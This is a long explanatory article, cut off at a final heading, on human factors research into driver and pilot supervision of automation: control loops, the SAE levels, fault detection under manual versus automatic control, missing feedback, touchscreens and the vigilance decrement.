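# Human-automation teaming and broken control loops: the human factors research behind car interface safety

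## Control loops and the driver's changing place in them

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to build machines that suit them. One branch, human-automation teaming, deals with tasks that a person shares with an automatic system, such as flying a plane with an autopilot, running a power plant with automatic controls, and now driving a car that can steer and brake for itself. Researchers have studied such pairings since the 1940s and have repeatedly explained their failures as what engineers call a broken control loop. In a broken loop, action or information stops passing between the person, the machine and the surroundings, so an error that somebody could have corrected goes uncorrected.

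The easiest control loop to analyse is that of a driver steering by hand. The driver's goal is to keep the car near the middle of the lane, and the driver acts by turning the steering wheel. This changes the controlled process, the car's sideways motion, which wind, slope and ruts also disturb. The driver gets feedback by seeing the lane lines shift and by feeling the car's movement through the hands and seat. The driver then compares the car's position with the goal and corrects the steering, which starts the cycle again. A driver who looks down at a phone still has the goal and still holds the wheel, but loses most of the feedback and soon stops making useful corrections.

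How soon that matters depends on the car's path. *Supervisory Behaviour In Automobile Driving*, a paper on models of vehicle control, puts a number on it with time-to-line-crossing, the time left before the car reaches either edge of the lane if the steering stays as it is. On a straight road this is roughly

T = d / (v sin θ)

where d is the distance from the car's side to the lane edge, v the speed and θ the angle between the car's heading and the lane. Take a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, travelling at 100 km/h and pointing one degree off. It has 0.9 metres to spare and uses them up in about 1.9 seconds. At half the speed, or half the angle, it has 3.7. The experiment in the paper had people drive at several speeds with their view of the road temporarily blocked, which is a direct way of asking how long a driver can leave the loop open.

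### Loops inside loops

Lane keeping is only the innermost part of driving. Most researchers divide the rest along lines that the Dutch psychologist John Michon set out in 1985, and Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, present his levels as three nested loops:

- The operational loop runs in milliseconds to seconds. The driver steers, brakes and accelerates to hold a position in the lane and a distance from the car ahead.
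- The tactical loop runs in seconds to minutes. The driver notices objects and events, responds to them, changes lanes and gets through junctions.
- The strategic loop runs in minutes to hours. The driver picks a destination and finds the way there.

Each loop sets goals for the one inside it. A decision to leave at the next exit requires a lane change, which requires a few seconds of steering. Inner loops also affect outer ones, because careless steering can bring the car close to a neighbouring car and create an event the driver has to deal with. The loops' time scales are also only approximate. On a winding mountain road or in stop-and-go traffic, the driver detects and responds to events almost continuously.

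In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, a paper from a Saab project, Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau objected that Michon wanted a model in which control switches between the three levels, whereas drivers hold the lane, overtake a lorry and keep track of the fuel level at the same time. Their own model has four loops that run simultaneously, and a driver is properly in control only when all four are under control. Tracking takes under a second per cycle and almost no attention. Regulating, which covers target speeds and movements relative to other traffic, takes between a second and a minute. Monitoring lasts from ten minutes to the whole trip. Targeting, the choice of destination, takes a few minutes and mostly happens before departure.

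In Merat and colleagues' version of Michon, the loops run at the same time and depend on one another, so the two schemes now differ mainly in where they divide one loop from the next. The Saab model better shows how a disturbance in one loop affects the others. A new arrival time at the top can produce riskier manoeuvres further down, and a safety system that suddenly cuts in at the bottom disturbs the manoeuvre under way. Hollnagel and colleagues also treat the driver and the car as one joint system, because the car's automatic functions now do some of the controlling.

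### In, on and out of the loop

For years, researchers used "out of the loop" to describe the driver's position once the car takes over the innermost loop, but they meant different things by it. Some applied the phrase to any driver who had given up the wheel and pedals. Others reserved it for drivers who had stopped watching the traffic and the system, and a few linked it with daydreaming. A driver who watches the road attentively while the car steers itself is out of the loop in the first sense but not the second, so two laboratories could study the same person in the same car and report opposite findings.

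Merat and colleagues wrote their paper to end this confusion. They belonged to a working group that Europe, North America and Japan used to share findings on vehicle automation. The sixteen of them came from universities and research institutes, from carmakers including BMW, General Motors, Honda, Nissan and Volvo, and from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Even these specialists found they disagreed about what "the loop" was. Researchers wanted a shared definition so they could compare results. Manufacturers needed one to specify what the driver must do while a feature is on, and regulators needed one to judge how a given kind of automation affects the driver. In 2009, an international group supporting UN vehicle rules had proposed a definition based on being "aware", "monitoring" and giving "input", but it left those words undefined.

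The 2018 definition rests on whether the driver is physically controlling the car and whether the driver is monitoring the situation.

| | Monitoring the driving situation | Not monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
| **In physical control** | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| **Not in physical control** | On the loop | Out of the loop |

The top right corner shows that a driver can be out of the loop by daydreaming, even in a car with no automation.

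Merat and colleagues tie monitoring to situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around, understanding it, including the state of the automation, and foreseeing what comes next. Looking at the road is therefore not enough. Merat and colleagues do not require conscious effort, because an experienced driver on a familiar road can do this more or less automatically. They also describe the three positions as regions on a continuum. For example, if a car does the steering but keeps feeding forces back through the wheel, a driver with their hands on it remains partly in the steering loop.

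Others had used the same grid with different labels. In *Hands and Feet Free Driving*, a 2014 conference paper, Banks and Stanton called a driver who has handed over control but keeps watching "passive", and counted that driver as in the loop. They were arguing against an earlier suggestion that high automation removes the operator from the loop entirely. Much of this dispute is about words, but calling a watching driver "in the loop" suggests that watching is about as good as driving. The term "on the loop" leaves that question to be settled by experiment.

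The agreed definition has a measurement problem. Merat and colleagues insist on separating the situations that put a driver out of the loop from the consequences of being there, but in discussing methods they allow researchers to infer that drivers are out of the loop from a late or clumsy response to an impending collision. Researchers who do this cannot then use the same response to show that being out of the loop makes drivers slow. Merat and colleagues do ask for a separate measure of monitoring, such as where the driver is looking, and a study needs one to avoid circular reasoning.

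### From operator to supervisor

A driver who is on the loop rather than in it does supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automatic system and watching it instead of controlling the process directly. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and following distance, is an everyday example. The driver chooses 110 km/h and a gap, the car works the accelerator and brakes, and the driver checks that it is doing so sensibly. This is still a control loop with a goal, actions and feedback, but the driver now controls the ACC system. The driver can change a setting, switch the system off or step on a pedal.

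Carmakers added automation in steps, which Banks and Stanton list as adaptive cruise control (ACC), then automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, then systems that nudge the steering to keep the car in its lane. When a car combines sustained control of speed and steering, the driver has nothing left to do with hands or feet. Banks and Stanton would rather have that driver actively supervise the automation by issuing commands than only monitor it.

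SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is the usual scale for these steps and has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The important boundary for the driver's duty is between Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the car automates the innermost loop by steering and controlling its speed, but it can recognise only some of the objects and events on the road. The driver must watch the road at all times to catch the rest, and step in without being asked. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car performs both inner loops within set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road, but must respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume control. The car must keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal.

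SAE International describes the driver's remaining duty at Level 3 as being "receptive", and compares it to noticing a fire alarm when it rings without having monitored it. In the terms of the grid above, the driver must be on the loop at Level 2 but may be out of the loop at Level 3.

The SAE levels describe the role that the manufacturer intends for the driver. Under SAE's rules, someone who ignores the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". An investigator can therefore use a car's level to establish what the person was supposed to be doing, but not what they did.

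Some researchers doubt that the boundary means much, even as a statement of intent. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call it "highly technical and highly tenuous". They ask how people who are detached from the controls and have no duty to pay attention can know what to do when the car suddenly requires them to act. Merat and colleagues similarly concede that a driver who is free by design to leave the loop may need to stay on it, given how systems actually behave.

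Most drivers do not face this question yet. Almost every assisted-driving system on the market in February 2026, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, was Level 2, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026). Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have introduced Level 3 in the United States, had recently halted its programme there, and Ford was planning an eyes-off system for 2028. China is moving faster. It granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and introduced mandatory safety standards for Levels 3 and 4 in August 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

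### Why pedals and steering feel belong to the interface

A supervisor depends on information about the system, which comes through the human-machine interface (HMI). Carsten and Martens argue that this term should cover every channel between driver and car, a much wider meaning than the everyday one of the screens and perhaps the chimes.

A car's controls work in both directions. A brake pedal carries the driver's command to the car, and its resistance gives the driver some sense of how the car is responding. The steering wheel does the same for the front tyres. Designers can add feedback through vibrations, pulses or a gentle push on the wheel. Drivers also get information from the car's motion. For example, a driver with cruise control on may feel the car slow down and look up to find out why.

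Carsten and Martens give an example in which the screen is plainly a poorer source of information than the car's motion. In the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class they reviewed, a small steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when automatic steering was on but not working properly. A driver who is watching the road, as Level 2 demands, is unlikely to see that change. Without a sound, the driver learns that the steering has dropped out when the car begins to drift. Someone who assessed only the display would conclude that it had informed the driver, and would miss that the driver found out from the drift.

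Even SAE's Level 3 relies on this wider interface. Under the SAE standard, a person who is not watching the road is expected to notice a burst tyre from the car pulling to one side, whether or not the car issues a takeover request.

### Where the ideas came from

Nearly all of this work began in fields other than driving. During the Second World War the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik described the human operator as an element in a control system, in work published in 1947 and 1948, after his death. Norman Mackworth, also at Cambridge, studied how long people can keep watch for rare signals, with radar operators in mind, and published in 1948. In the United States, Alphonse Chapanis and Paul Fitts investigated cockpit controls and instruments for the air force. In 1951 Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. Engineers have used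 such "Fitts lists" to divide up tasks ever since.

Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and William Ferrell wrote about supervisory control of remote manipulators in 1967, and the idea spread through the 1970s. Sheridan and William Verplank added a scale of levels of automation in 1978. The phrase "out of the loop" appears in a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, one of the earliest uses that Merat and colleagues found. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel ran experiments on being out of the loop from 1979, and Mica Endsley turned the phrase into a formal concept, working with Esin Kiris in 1995 and David Kaber in 1997.

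Cockpit automation became a separate research subject with a 1980 paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) examined the jobs that automation leaves to people. In the same year, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed cognitive systems engineering, which studies person and machine as a single system. In 2004, Nancy Leveson of MIT published a model that uses control loops to analyze accidents.

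Research on driving had meanwhile developed separately. James Gibson and Laurence Crooks published a theory of driving in 1938, A. James McKnight and Bert Adams divided the task into about 1,700 subtasks in 1970, and Duane McRuer and colleagues modelled steering as a control problem in 1977. Michon's levels followed in 1985. Adaptive cruise control brought the two lines of work together in the 1990s, when ordinary motorists, most of them untrained for it, began to supervise an automatic system in everyday driving.

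## What manual control tells the driver, and how automation hides it

Steering by hand shows a driver where the car is going and how much effort it takes to keep it there. Drivers compensate for changes in the car, so the effort can reveal a problem that the car's path does not. If a tyre slowly loses pressure and the car starts pulling left, the driver holds the wheel slightly to the right to stay in the lane. A passenger watching only the lane lines sees nothing wrong, but the driver can feel that the car needs more correction than it did ten minutes ago. When automation steers, it makes the same correction, and the driver, like the passenger, may not notice that anything is wrong.

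### Person and vehicle as one controller

Duane McRuer, an American engineer, measured how people correct errors by hand, first in aircraft and later in cars. In the basic experiment, a person watches a marker drift away from a target and uses a stick to bring it back. McRuer and his colleagues changed how the marker responded to the stick, and found that people changed their own behaviour to suit. Person and machine together went on behaving in much the same way. The crossover model puts that regularity in one line:

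Y_p · Y_c ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

It holds for frequencies near ω_c. The symbols mean the following:

- Y_p is the person's response, the control movement that a given error produces. Y_c is the vehicle's response to that movement. Their product describes what happens to an error on one trip round the loop.
- ω is the frequency of the error in radians per second. A slow drift has a low frequency and a quick wobble a high one. A full cycle is 2π radians, so 3 radians per second is about one cycle every two seconds.
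- ω_c is the crossover frequency. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, define it as the frequency at which the product has a size of exactly one. The loop suppresses slower errors well and does little about faster ones, so a high ω_c means tight control.
- τ is the effective time delay in seconds, which covers seeing the error, deciding what to do and moving the muscles. The term e^(−jωτ) stands for this delay. It makes the response later without making it smaller.
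- j is the square root of minus one, which engineers use to keep track of timing as well as size. Dividing by jω means that the vehicle moves at a speed proportional to the error, which puts its response a quarter of a cycle behind.

The vehicle moves back towards centre at a speed equal to ω_c times its error τ seconds earlier. A driver with an ω_c of 3 who is 0.2 metres off centre moves back at 0.6 metres per second. Because of the delay, the driver is still correcting for the full 0.2 metres after the car has covered part of that distance, and so tends to overshoot.

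Whether the overshoots die out depends on how late the correction arrives. A correction that is half a cycle late, or π radians, pushes the vehicle the same way as the error and makes it grow. The division by jω already uses up π/2 of that allowance, and at the crossover frequency the delay uses up another ω_cτ. What remains is the phase margin:

φ_m = π/2 − ω_cτ

An illustrative driver shows how quickly the margin can disappear.

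| Crossover frequency ω_c | Delay τ | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rad/s | 0.3 s | about 38° |
| 3 rad/s | 0.5 s | about 4° |
| 3 rad/s | 0.52 s | about 0° |
| 1.8 rad/s | 0.5 s | about 38° |

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car settles after a small overshoot. With 0.5 seconds it weaves for a long time, and beyond 0.52 seconds each swing is bigger than the last. The driver can restore the full margin by correcting more gently, as the bottom row of the table shows, but errors then take longer to correct. Anything that delays the driver's information or the car's response reduces the same margin.

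The vehicle also determines how hard the person must work. If the stick sets the vehicle's speed, the person only has to respond in proportion to the error. When it sets acceleration instead, the person must also respond to how fast the error is changing. Engineers call this generating lead, and it takes quicker hand movements.

The formula covers only the correction of existing errors, while real drivers also see bends coming and steer in advance. But the adaptation McRuer found matters for fault detection. If people adjust to keep the combined behaviour of person and vehicle constant, a change in the vehicle may barely affect its path and will show instead in their hand movements.

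### Noticing a fault by hand and by eye

By the mid-1970s, experiments had given conflicting results on whether people use that signal. In 1969, Laurence Young reported that people who only watched a system took two to five times as long to notice a change in its behaviour as people who were controlling it. But in 1975, A. R. Ephrath found that participants in simulated landings noticed failures sooner, and missed fewer, when an autopilot was flying the part that failed.

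Wickens and Kessel tried to find out why in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (1977), the report behind their 1979 journal paper. In their experiment, a cursor had to follow a moving target around a small screen. Five student pilots moved the cursor with a joystick in manual trials and watched a computer move it in autopilot trials. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the computer's delay for each student until its errors were about as large as the student's own.

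At unpredictable moments, the computer changed how the cursor responded to the stick. The response followed the formula (1 − a)/s + a/s², where the 1/s term means that the stick sets the cursor's speed and the 1/s² term means that it sets the acceleration. In each change, a jumped from 0.3 to 0.9, so the stick went from mainly controlling speed to mainly controlling acceleration. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed. If they didn't respond within six seconds, the cursor returned to normal and the change counted as a miss. Each student had 30 changes while controlling the cursor and 30 while watching it, and the same numbers again at each of two difficulty levels of an extra tracking task for the left hand.

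All five students noticed the changes sooner when they were controlling by hand, but they did not notice more of them. Without the extra task, their average hit rate was 48% by hand and 69% when watching. False alarms were slightly more common when watching, at 14% of the intervals without a fault, compared with 12% by hand. Wickens and Kessel combined hits and false alarms into a single measure of sensitivity and described manual detection as only slightly less accurate. Still, the students failed to report about half of the faults in a cursor they were steering themselves, so the experiment supports the claim that manual control speeds up detection much more strongly than the claim that it improves accuracy.

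The crossover model plausibly explains the misses. A student who adapts well to the new response keeps the cursor close to the target, which removes the visible evidence of the change. The laboratory autopilot had a fixed gain and delay and could not adapt, so its errors grew on the screen after a fault. Faults are harder for an observer to detect when the autopilot compensates for them.

### What the hands contribute

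Wickens and Kessel attributed the faster manual detections to proprioception, the body's sense of its own position, movement and effort. After a fault, the students' hands sped up before they pulled the trigger. Faster hand movement 0.6 seconds after the fault was also correlated with earlier detection, although the visible error predicted detection time better and all the correlations were modest. Manual detections accumulated quickly in the first second or two and then more slowly, whereas watchers' detections accumulated at a steadier rate. Wickens and Kessel thought the early burst came from information from the hand, which faded as the student got used to the new movements.

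Their 1977 design may have understated the effect, because the same students did both jobs and could use what they had learned by controlling when they watched. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens therefore gave the jobs to separate groups, using 18 new students. This time the students controlling by hand were faster and more accurate, and their advantage on a combined score was about five times as large as before. After three days, some groups changed jobs. Students who had first controlled the cursor were then better at watching it than beginners. Three days of watching did not help students who watched for another three, and it gave those who moved to manual control only a small head start, which disappeared after a day.

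Practice at controlling a system seems to teach people something about it that they can use later as supervisors. The experiments lasted six days, so they cannot show how long the benefit lasts after a person stops controlling the system.

Kessel and Wickens tested the explanation more directly by comparing a joystick that had 520 grams of resistance with one that had none, according to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection. They expected people to detect faults less well without the resistance, but people did just as well. This is evidence against the force of the stick as the source of information. The information could still come from the movement of the hand, because a stick without resistance still moves, and people can sense how far and how fast their hand is going. These experiments do not prove that heavier steering helps drivers notice faults.

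Better evidence comes from a 1980 experiment, described by Gawron, that gave people a second task. Mental arithmetic made people who were only watching the system worse at detecting faults, but an extra tracking task did not. Among people controlling the system by hand, the tracking task was what impaired detection. We would expect this if watchers rely on seeing and thinking while controllers rely partly on their hands. *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment* (Micalizzi and Wickens, 1980) concludes that automation may not reduce a person's workload and may only move it from acting to perceiving and thinking. It also explains that manual control is often impossible because some systems respond so slowly, or are so unstable, that a person cannot control them without automation in the innermost loop.

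Studies in landing simulators found the opposite. In 1977, Ephrath and Renwick Curry tested 15 professional pilots and again found that they detected failures more slowly when the failed axis was under manual control. All the failures that pilots missed were on an axis they were flying by hand. One likely reason is the kind of fault. As Wickens and Kessel pointed out, Ephrath's earlier failures pushed the aircraft gradually off its path without changing how it responded, so pilots could feel little difference through the controls. Landing an aircraft is also much harder work than following a target on a screen. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that manual control helps if it supplies cues to the fault and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them, and otherwise only adds work. Gawron finds this "eminently plausible", and it fits the results better than a general rule in favour of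 either manual control or monitoring.

### Norman's case against missing feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, a 1989 report that appeared in print in 1990, Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that people fall out of the loop because they get too little feedback, and that automation causes trouble only when its designers leave the feedback out. He supported this with three incidents from aviation. If he is right, the advantage of manual control is not in itself a reason to automate less.

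In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The imbalance would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it, increasing the correction until it could correct no further. By the time the crew could see that something was wrong, they had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged.

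The crew in Norman's fuel-leak case had better luck. They were cruising at 35,000 feet with all three engines drawing fuel from tank 2 when the second officer noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling. He couldn't explain it, but he told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin window. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. The autopilot had been keeping the wings level as the fuel load became uneven. When the first officer switched it off, the aircraft began to roll, and the second officer returned to report fuel streaming from the wing. The imbalance had reached about 2,000 pounds.

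Norman's remaining case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on approach to an airport on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, killing the captain. The first officer had called out that they were too low, but the captain had not replied. He was incapacitated and may already have been dead. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. He often flew low and rarely answered such calls, so his silence gave no warning, although the steep descent and high speed were other signs of trouble. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

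Norman then asked readers to imagine a captain handing control either to an autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. To the captain, both are automation. If an engine began to lose power, the autopilot would compensate silently. The first officer would also compensate, but would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Well before anyone knew the cause, that remark would prompt the captain to investigate, as the second officer's remark about the fuel gauge did.

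The comparison isolates feedback well, because the captain gives up the same amount of control in each case. But it assumes that the colleague will speak up, which didn't happen in the Cape Cod crash. Norman's own evidence suggests that handing control to a person helps only when the crew habitually speaks up.

He also explained why engineers so often leave feedback out. An autopilot has its own sensors, so it can hold a heading without displaying anything to the crew. An engineer whose job is to make it hold a heading can therefore finish without adding feedback. The crew needs the extra information only when something unexpected happens, which the engineer's specification may not cover. Norman concluded that automation should become either less capable or more capable.

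### Why an alarm is a poor substitute

The simplest way to add feedback is to fit an alarm that sounds when some measurement passes a limit. Norman regarded the overuse of such alarms as an example of how not to inform people. An alarm of this kind reduces a developing situation to a single event, and somebody has to decide in advance what limit should trigger it.

*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator experiment in which ice built up on a light twin-engined aircraft. The ice tended to raise the nose, and the autopilot moved the control column forward to hold it down. After 92 seconds the column could go no further, and without intervention the aircraft would stall.

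Suppose the column moves forward at a steady rate. An alarm at 80% of its travel would sound about 18 seconds before the column reached its limit. An alarm at 20% would give about 74 seconds, but it would probably also sound in ordinary manoeuvres, and pilots would learn to ignore it. An alarm based on the aircraft's path would be worse than either, because the autopilot holds the path steady until it can no longer do so, and the warning would come only as control was lost. A crew who can see the column creeping forward do not depend on an alarm threshold and can judge how fast the problem is growing.

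If every instrument has its own alarm threshold, one fault can also set off several buzzers, none of which identifies the cause. False alarms take up time even when people respond to them sensibly. In an experiment that Gawron reviews, 39 maritime students diagnosed faults in a simulated ship. When some of the alarms were false, the students checked the automatic systems more often but took longer to solve problems.

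Alarms are useful, though Norman's argument tends to obscure this. In 1968 Donald Vreuls and colleagues tested how well pilots noticed autopilot failures during simulated final approaches. When the autopilot drifted slowly off course, pilots missed 5 of 216 failures and took about 7 seconds to notice the rest. When it stopped controlling, they missed 39 of 216 and took about 16 seconds, because this kind of failure produces no visible movement at first. A caution light reduced the number of misses. An alarm therefore suits a definite event, such as a system switching itself off, while a gradual change calls for information that also changes gradually.

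In *The Human Side of Automation*, a talk on self-driving cars, Norman (2014) gave parking sensors as an example of gradual feedback. The beeps come faster as the car approaches an obstacle, so the driver hears both the distance and how quickly it is shrinking. He wanted automated cars to provide similar information about how hard the automation is working and how close it is to its limits. He argued that drivers need this more urgently than pilots, because pilots usually have minutes to sort out a problem and drivers may have one or two seconds. But he also warned that too many signals are worse than too few, and that a steady beep for every function would soon be as annoying as a cockpit full of alarms.

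### Missing feedback or unnoticed feedback?

Norman himself pointed out a difficulty with his account, which is that the information was not strictly missing in either of his autopilot cases. Both autopilots worked by turning the same control wheels that the pilots used, so the wheel showed how much the autopilot was correcting. In the Cape Cod crash, too, the first officer had enough information to see that the approach was wrong. Norman wrote that the feedback was potentially available but that nobody attended to it properly.

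While writing the report, Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer had read the accident report but still didn't notice the wheel. Norman and his colleagues decided afterwards that the wheel's position was not a very noticeable cue.

This changes the claim from "operators lack feedback" to "operators lack feedback they will notice". The new claim is more believable but harder to refute, because any cue that a crew overlooks can count afterwards as inadequate. A fair test has to specify the cues beforehand and see whether people notice them. The 2025 experiment by van den Eijkel and colleagues comes close to that.

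Twenty airline and commercial pilots flew in a moving simulator and talked aloud as if to a co-pilot. Each faced the icing problem and a gradual engine failure, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The control column moved whenever the autopilot acted, as in Norman's cases. The engine failure also showed on a pressure gauge, but no display showed an obvious sign of icing.

| Problem | Flown by | Average time to notice | Most common first cue |
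|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 s | Engine pressure gauge (13 of 20 pilots) |
| Engine failure | Hand | 20.8 s | Aircraft's motion and the need to correct it (13 of 20) |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 s | Movement of the column (12 of 20) |
| Icing | Hand | 69.8 s | Need to keep correcting the nose (20 of 20) |

The engine failure results support Norman. With a usable gauge in view, pilots on autopilot noticed the problem as quickly as pilots flying by hand. In the icing scenario, without a gauge, pilots on autopilot were about eight seconds slower, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Eight pilots on autopilot noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand.

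The column's movement was an unreliable cue. During the engine failure it turned steadily towards an angle of 30 degrees, but none of the 20 pilots named it as the first thing they noticed, although 13 had their hands on it. Most had seen the gauge first. During the icing the column was the main cue, and the 13 pilots who kept their hands on it while the autopilot flew noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than the other seven. Two of the 13 noticed it only at the stall, compared with six of the seven. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held on may also have been more alert. Even so, one would expect this sort of difference if a moving control is easier to feel than to see.

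The two pilots who flew by hand into a stall show that manual control does not always alert people to a problem. They had been pushing the nose down, or adjusting the trim to do it for them, apparently without realising it. They were compensating by hand, much as the autopilot did on the China Airlines flight. The controls gave them feedback as direct as it can be, but they did not notice it in time.

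Norman was right that automation need not slow people down when they have a cue they will notice. But automation removes one such cue that manual control provides, the person's own effort, so designers must replace it. A control that moves with the automation partly replaces it. Some newer aircraft lack even that cue, because their electronic controls stay still while the autopilot flies.

### Controls that lost their feel

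Drivers can lose feedback even when none of the driving is automated. Carmakers have moved many functions from buttons and knobs to touchscreens. A driver can find a knob by touch, from its position and shape, and a click confirms that it has moved. A touchscreen feels the same everywhere, so the driver must look to find the target and usually look again to check the result. Each look away from the road opens the steering loop, and the car in the earlier lane-keeping example had only 1.9 seconds to spare.

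In *Touchscreens in Motion* (2025), Xiyuan Shen and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute measured how driving and using a touchscreen interfere with each other. Sixteen people used a touchscreen while driving in a simulator, sometimes with a memory task as well. Once they began to use the screen, they drifted from side to side in the lane 42% more often. Their speed and accuracy on the screen were 58% lower than when they were not driving, and fell by another 17% under the heaviest memory load.

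That load also made each glance at the screen 26% shorter. The shorter glances were not necessarily safer, because drivers got less done with them. Drivers also reached for the screen before looking at it in 71% of cases, up from 63%. Reaching first works well with a knob, because the driver can find it by touch, but on a touchscreen the driver still has to look for the target after the hand arrives. Shen and colleagues studied only touchscreens, so their figures do not show how much time a driver would save with buttons.

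Euro NCAP, the organisation that awards safety stars to new cars in Europe, has 2026 rating rules that reward physical controls for the indicators, hazard lights, windscreen wipers, horn and emergency call. It says this is meant to reduce the time drivers spend looking away from the road. The rules are not legally binding and carmakers can still fit large screens, but a car that puts these functions in a menu loses points towards its rating.

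## Why people watch automation poorly

Feedback closes a control loop only if someone attends to it. At Level 2, the driver has little to do except monitor. Researchers have known since the 1940s that people monitor badly, though they have been slower to agree on why.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led managers, designers and regulators to call for automation that would remove operators, and their errors, from such systems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this would not work. About 1,800 scholarly works had cited the paper by late 2016 (Strauch, 2017).

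Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also check that the automation is working and take over if it isn't.

Bainbridge held that nobody can effectively watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. The designer therefore adds an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the designer installed it to make them faster and more accurately than the operator can. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

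Taking over depends on skills that fade without practice. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while novices made it swing back and forth around the target. She thought that disuse particularly damages the sense of how strongly to correct and when. In McRuer's crossover model, the strength and timing of corrections determine whether an error dies out or grows. An operator who has only watched for a long time may make the process swing, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy control is the cause.

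The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation. Because something has usually gone wrong by then, the operator needs more skill than routine work requires. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human intervention least often, may need the most spending on operator training. She also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, which the next generation would not have.

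Her paper bases its argument on other people's findings and contains no new experiment. It also concerns trained staff, who often have minutes to respond. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. This standard is demanding for cars, which can leave their lane in 1.9 seconds.

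### Rare signals and the vigilance decrement

Bainbridge's half-hour limit came from Norman Mackworth's wartime research. British aircrews hunting submarines by radar over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer their watches went on, and the Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to find out why. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's Clock Test, in which a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal. Participants watched for up to two hours and reported the skips.

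Participants missed more skips after the first half-hour. Shalev calls the decline drastic, but the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10%, followed by a slower fall over the rest of the two hours. A 30-minute break restored performance completely. Participants who also had to listen for a telephone message were worse at spotting skips while they waited, but improved sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Others were warned to expect more skips when an aircraft on a second display entered a supposed danger zone, but this made no difference.

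Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and still disagree about its cause. Observers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may start to want stronger evidence before reporting a signal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, traces the dispute to 1963, when two teams using the same statistical theory reached opposite conclusions. The review also considers a simpler possibility, that observers look away or start thinking about something else. During such a lapse they report neither real signals nor false ones, which produces statistics much like those from a mixture of the other two causes. The cause matters in a car because a camera can detect a driver who looks away but may miss one who is looking at the road and no longer expects anything to happen.

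Bainbridge's claim that effective monitoring is "humanly impossible" is stronger than these experiments support. The Dalhousie review reproduces three sets of laboratory results in which observers still detected between half and three-quarters of the signals after 80 to 120 minutes. But those observers received about 30 signals an hour, whereas a car's automation may go for days without a serious mistake, and people detect rarer signals less reliably.

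Cabrall (2019), in *Human factors of monitoring driving automation*, found that ordinary driving matches the laboratory task poorly because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a signal or as the right response. Supervising automation matches it more closely, because the driver waits through long, monotonous periods for a rare event that could come at any time and from anywhere, and must then respond quickly.

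### Complacency under steady automation

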